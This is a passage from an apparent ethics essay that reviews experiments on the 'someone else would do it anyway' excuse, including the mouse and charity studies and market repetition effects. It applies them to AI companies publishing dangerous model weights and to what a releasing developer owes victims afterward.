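The researchers asked the people in groups to estimate p. Those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to take the money (correlation −0.54). The median estimate was about 10 percent, but given how people chose, the real chance was closer to 0.2 percent, so most of them had a stronger excuse than they realised.

The correlation could also arise because people who wanted the money persuaded themselves that others would take it too. To check their measure of beliefs, Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved people to predict the choices in a similar experiment. These predictions were very close to the participants' own, so widespread self-deception seems unlikely, although some individuals may have fooled themselves.

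Even among people who were certain that they couldn't save the mice, 17.9 percent refused the money. They seem to have followed a principle like Solzhenitsyn's "not through me".

In a second experiment, people could take €10 or have the researchers give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Groups were again more selfish than individuals. When people made the choice a second time, those in groups became more selfish still, while those deciding alone did not, on average. In another version, people chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost nobody after them refused it. A developer whose rival has already published its weights is in a similar position to the people who chose later.

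### Markets, or just more chances

An earlier experiment with mice had seemed to show that markets themselves make people less moral. In 2013, Falk and Szech had some people choose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life, while others bargained over €20 in pairs of one buyer and one seller. If a pair agreed on how to split the money, the mouse died. In the pairs, 26 of 36 sellers (72.2 percent) were willing to accept €10 or less, while 57 of the 124 people who chose alone (46.0 percent) took the €10. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2013), Breyer and Weimann argued for exactly the opposite interpretation of the results.

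Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed another problem. The pairs had bargained ten times, while the people choosing alone had chosen once. They ran a new study in Zurich with 666 participants, who could share up to 20 Swiss francs or let the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some bargained in a market and others simply chose, in each case either once or ten times. The table shows the proportion willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

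| | Once | Ten times, counting each person's lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference once the number of rounds was the same, but repetition did. This is partly because someone with ten chances needs to give in only once to count as willing. But when the researchers used each person's median price instead, the figures for ten rounds were still about 57 percent, well above those for a single round. Among people who chose ten times without a market, the whole increase came from those whose price varied. Bartling and colleagues suggest that such people may treat a good choice in one round as permission for a worse one in another.

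AI companies also decide whether to release weights each time they build a new model. A company that holds back nine dangerous models and publishes a tenth has a good record on average, but that one release is enough for M.

The dispute also shows why one successful repetition isn't enough. *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) argues that a finding about behaviour should also hold when the experiment's rules change meaningfully. Falk and Szech's gap between the two groups reappeared in Zurich with a different good cause, but their explanation didn't hold when the design changed.

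### When a clear norm gets in the way

Neither market study isolated the replacement excuse, because either person in a pair could save the mouse or the operation by refusing every deal. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, directly examined whether people justify selfish choices by saying that someone else would make them anyway. Their evidence is consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect.

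An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), made a stronger claim. It reported that people didn't use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm and someone else could act in their place. The later wording is more cautious, so the role of norms seems likely but not established.

Norms don't always help, either. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference abstract about buyers, cites an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues on markets where people could trade more than one unit. In those markets, the replacement excuse explained a complete collapse of moral standards, and people stopped complying with the norm. The market for open weights is more like these than like single-unit markets, because a developer that publishes can supply all the users another developer turned away.

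If norms do restrain people, their effect on AI releases depends on whether developers share a norm against dangerous ones. One respected company may now publish what another keeps private, so the norm is probably weak. This gives some support to Glover's fear about what would happen if people came to believe the excuse. A company that uses the excuse in public may weaken the disapproval that had been stopping others.

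### From students to companies

None of these studies shows how often AI companies act on the excuse. The participants were mostly students with small sums at stake and no customers to lose. A company has lawyers, a reputation and employees who may object. It also has far more money at stake and more time to find out what its rivals are doing.

Of these differences, reputation should make a company more careful than an anonymous student, but experience may make it less careful. Students who repeated the group experiment became more selfish, and the people who run companies have had much more practice. They can also use the excuse on each other. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

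The experiments are most useful as a warning against relying on a developer's sincerity. Many people who would have saved a mouse on their own took the money once they could expect somebody else to take it. So a developer that honestly believes it would never have published without rivals may well be right. But its rivals may expect it to publish too, and these shared expectations can produce the releases that each of them predicted. The experiments can't show whether the excuse is a good one, since people may be acting on a sound argument or a bad one.

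### What A owes after the release

Even if A deserves only a little blame, it may still owe the hospital a serious response. Kiener takes an example from Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver called it bad luck and went home. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part, explaining what happened, assuring them that he had been careful, and sometimes apologising.

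Kiener bases this on Gardner's idea that a reason persists when someone fails to do what it required, and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had a reason to protect the child, and since he can no longer do that, he should at least treat the parents with respect.

If the lorry driver told the child's parents that another lorry had been right behind him and would have hit the child anyway, that would be a terrible thing to offer them in place of an explanation, even if it were true. A does something similar if it tells the hospital only that B would have published too.

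Most philosophers don't share Kiener's view that someone can be morally responsible without any fault. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks that people have to answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's accident doesn't. This objection doesn't help A much, because publishing the weights was a considered decision. Others can reasonably ask A what its tests found, what it knew about B, and whether it would have held back if B had.

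Kiener suggests that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, there may be little need to blame them, unless their answers reveal some fault. That may be right for the driver. But if A answers that it saw the danger and published anyway to keep its customers, the hospital has good reason to blame it.

A also owes the hospital practical help. It knows its model better than the hospital does, so it can explain which kinds of attack the model is good at and lend engineers to restore the systems. If nobody knows whether M used A's model or B's, both companies can help investigators find out. A could also announce in advance that it will answer for attacks made with its weights. Kiener thinks that people can take responsibility in this way, and that doing so removes the unfairness of singling them out.

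The replacement excuse gives A a reason to give up some of what it gained. If A is right that its release changed nothing for the victims, then the release mainly changed which company got the customers, and A can't say it would have had that money anyway. Barry and Øverland thought that Tom should share the proceeds of his precious stones with Robinson's relatives, and a Dutch court took some of van Anraat's profits. A's case is milder than van Anraat's, since most of its income comes from people who do no harm, so taking all of it would be excessive. But A has little ground to object to spending part of its gain on those who were hurt.

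Some of that money should go to defences, which can do good even in a full-replacement case, because a repaired flaw stops attackers who use B's model as well as those who use A's. Suppose misusers do 10 units of harm a month for 24 months, whichever developer publishes. A would have prevented none of it by holding back. But if A starts paying for security fixes after four months, and these cut the harm to 8 units a month, A prevents 40 units over the remaining 20 months.

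A might reply that somebody else will pay for the fixes if it doesn't. This is the replacement excuse again, but this time A can check it by asking the software's maintainers whether anyone has offered.
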